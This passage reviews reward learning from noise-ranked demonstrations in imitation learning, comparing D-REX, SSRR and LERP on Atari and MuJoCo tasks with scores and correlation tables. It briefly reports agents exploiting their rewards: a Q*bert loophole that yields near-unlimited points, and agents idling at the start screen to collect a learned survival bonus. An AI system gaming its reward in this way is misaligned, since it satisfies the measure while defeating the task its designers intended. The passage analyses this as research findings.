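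D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In six of the seven games, even its worst run scored higher than the demonstrator's worst. Pong was the exception in both comparisons, because optimising the learned reward there made the agent much worse than the cloned policy. On Hopper, another imitation method, GAIL, scored 2,700 points, more than D-REX.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Brown and colleagues trained three agents per task from different random seeds and reported the one with the highest true score. A user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't select an agent this way. Results on Hopper also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,574 around the average of 2,072.

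The score in Q*bert comes from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. An agent rewarded only for staying alive scored 17,074 in that game, 20 times the best demonstration. The same reward, which uses no comparisons, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider and Breakout, for a total of three of the seven games. D-REX did better than this reward in every game except Pong, so its rankings added something useful. The clearest cases are Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing.

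The Atari tests also relied on a small amount of human judgement. For each game, Brown and colleagues added four trajectories in which the agent did nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these four, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that adding them builds some knowledge of the task into the reward.

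None of these experiments tests the logarithmic formula, because they measure the score of one policy rather than the volume of the feasible set. Brown and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would fix a set of features and count how many random weight vectors remain consistent with the noise-ranked pairs as more pairs are added.

### How fast performance falls with noise

A year later, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accepted that more noise usually means worse behaviour but objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three trajectories with learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least to most noise. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, r₂ divides the distance between them into two gaps. The loss is a convex function of each gap, so the total is smallest when the gaps are equal:

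r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2

The size of the noise levels doesn't affect this. A trajectory ranked halfway between the other two gets the same return whether its noise level is 1 percent or 50 percent.

Chen and colleagues measured how performance changed as they added noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted to each case explained 99.6 percent of the variation in performance on average. The assumption they attribute to D-REX explained 81.2 percent. The shape of the curve depended on the task and the policy.

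Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), estimates this curve without using the true reward. It first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains the reward to tell the demonstrations apart from the agent's behaviour. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward to give each trajectory the return that the curve assigns to its noise level.

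With a linear reward, each trajectory then gives an equation, w·Φ = a given number, instead of a half-space. A few equations can narrow down w far more than the same number of inequalities, but only if the given numbers are right. Fitting a smooth curve removes random errors in the rough reward but not consistent ones.

The researchers also changed how they generate trajectories, by adding noise while the rough reward is still being learned. They call this variant Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns for each combination of loss and trajectories.

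| Task | D-REX loss, cloned policy | SSRR loss, cloned policy | D-REX loss, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR loss, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, both losses failed with trajectories from a cloned policy and worked with the new trajectories, so the choice of trajectories mattered far more than the choice of loss. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new trajectories helped only when combined with the new loss.

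Policies trained with SSRR scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. D-REX again outperformed the best demonstration in all three tasks in this rerun, which partly supports the original claim. But Chen and colleagues also used the true reward to select their results, because they trained policies only on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with it.

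The researchers also tried SSRR on a real robot arm, which learned a table tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. They added up to eight random disturbances to the speed of each joint, which clearly made the stroke worse. The final policy succeeded in 75 percent of its attempts, and its successful shots were 32 percent faster than the demonstrations.

### Weighting pairs by their noise levels

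Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, keep the pairwise comparisons but take the size of the noise levels into account. Their method, LERP, divides the difference in learned returns by

√(log η_high − log η_low)

before putting it into the loss, where η_high and η_low are the two noise levels. For levels of 50 and 25 percent the divisor is 0.83, and for 95 and 5 percent it is 1.72. The second pair therefore needs about twice the difference in learned returns to reach the same loss. The divisor comes from an upper limit on how much two noisy policies can differ, so it may not match how much they actually differ. As written, it is also infinite if one trajectory has no noise, so such pairs would have no influence on the reward.

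Huo and colleagues compared LERP with D-REX and other methods on five MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games, using new demonstrations. They averaged scores over nine trials instead of reporting the best of three. LERP had the highest score in ten of the twelve tasks, including Hopper (2,809 against 1,541 for D-REX). D-REX scored higher than LERP in Q*bert, but in Pong it scored −20.6, slightly below random play (−20.2), and on Ant it scored 395, well below the cloned policy (697).

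The learned rewards were also less accurate at ranking pairs with similar noise levels. D-REX ranked 89.9 percent of all new pairs correctly, but only 76.3 percent of the one-sixth of pairs with the most similar noise levels. For LERP, the figures were 92.7 and 82.0 percent, respectively.

For an agent to outperform the demonstrator, its learned reward has to be accurate for behaviour better than anything in the reward's training data. Huo and colleagues tested this accuracy on trajectories from a better agent. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns for these trajectories and for the noisy ones that provided the rankings.

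| Task | D-REX, noisy trajectories | D-REX, better agent | LERP, noisy trajectories | LERP, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | −0.91 | 0.99 | −0.62 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | −0.07 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Humanoid | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

On Hopper, the D-REX reward ordered the noisy trajectories almost perfectly but put the better agent's trajectories in nearly the reverse order. One would expect this if noise-ranked pairs constrain the reward mainly along the direction from noisy to clean behaviour, since better agents may differ from one another in other directions. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found a near-zero correlation on Hopper, as their test combined training trajectories with unseen ones.

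These rewards still produced good policies. LERP's Hopper policy scored nearly three times as much as the cloned policy, even though the reward it was trained on was negatively correlated with the true returns of the better agent's trajectories.
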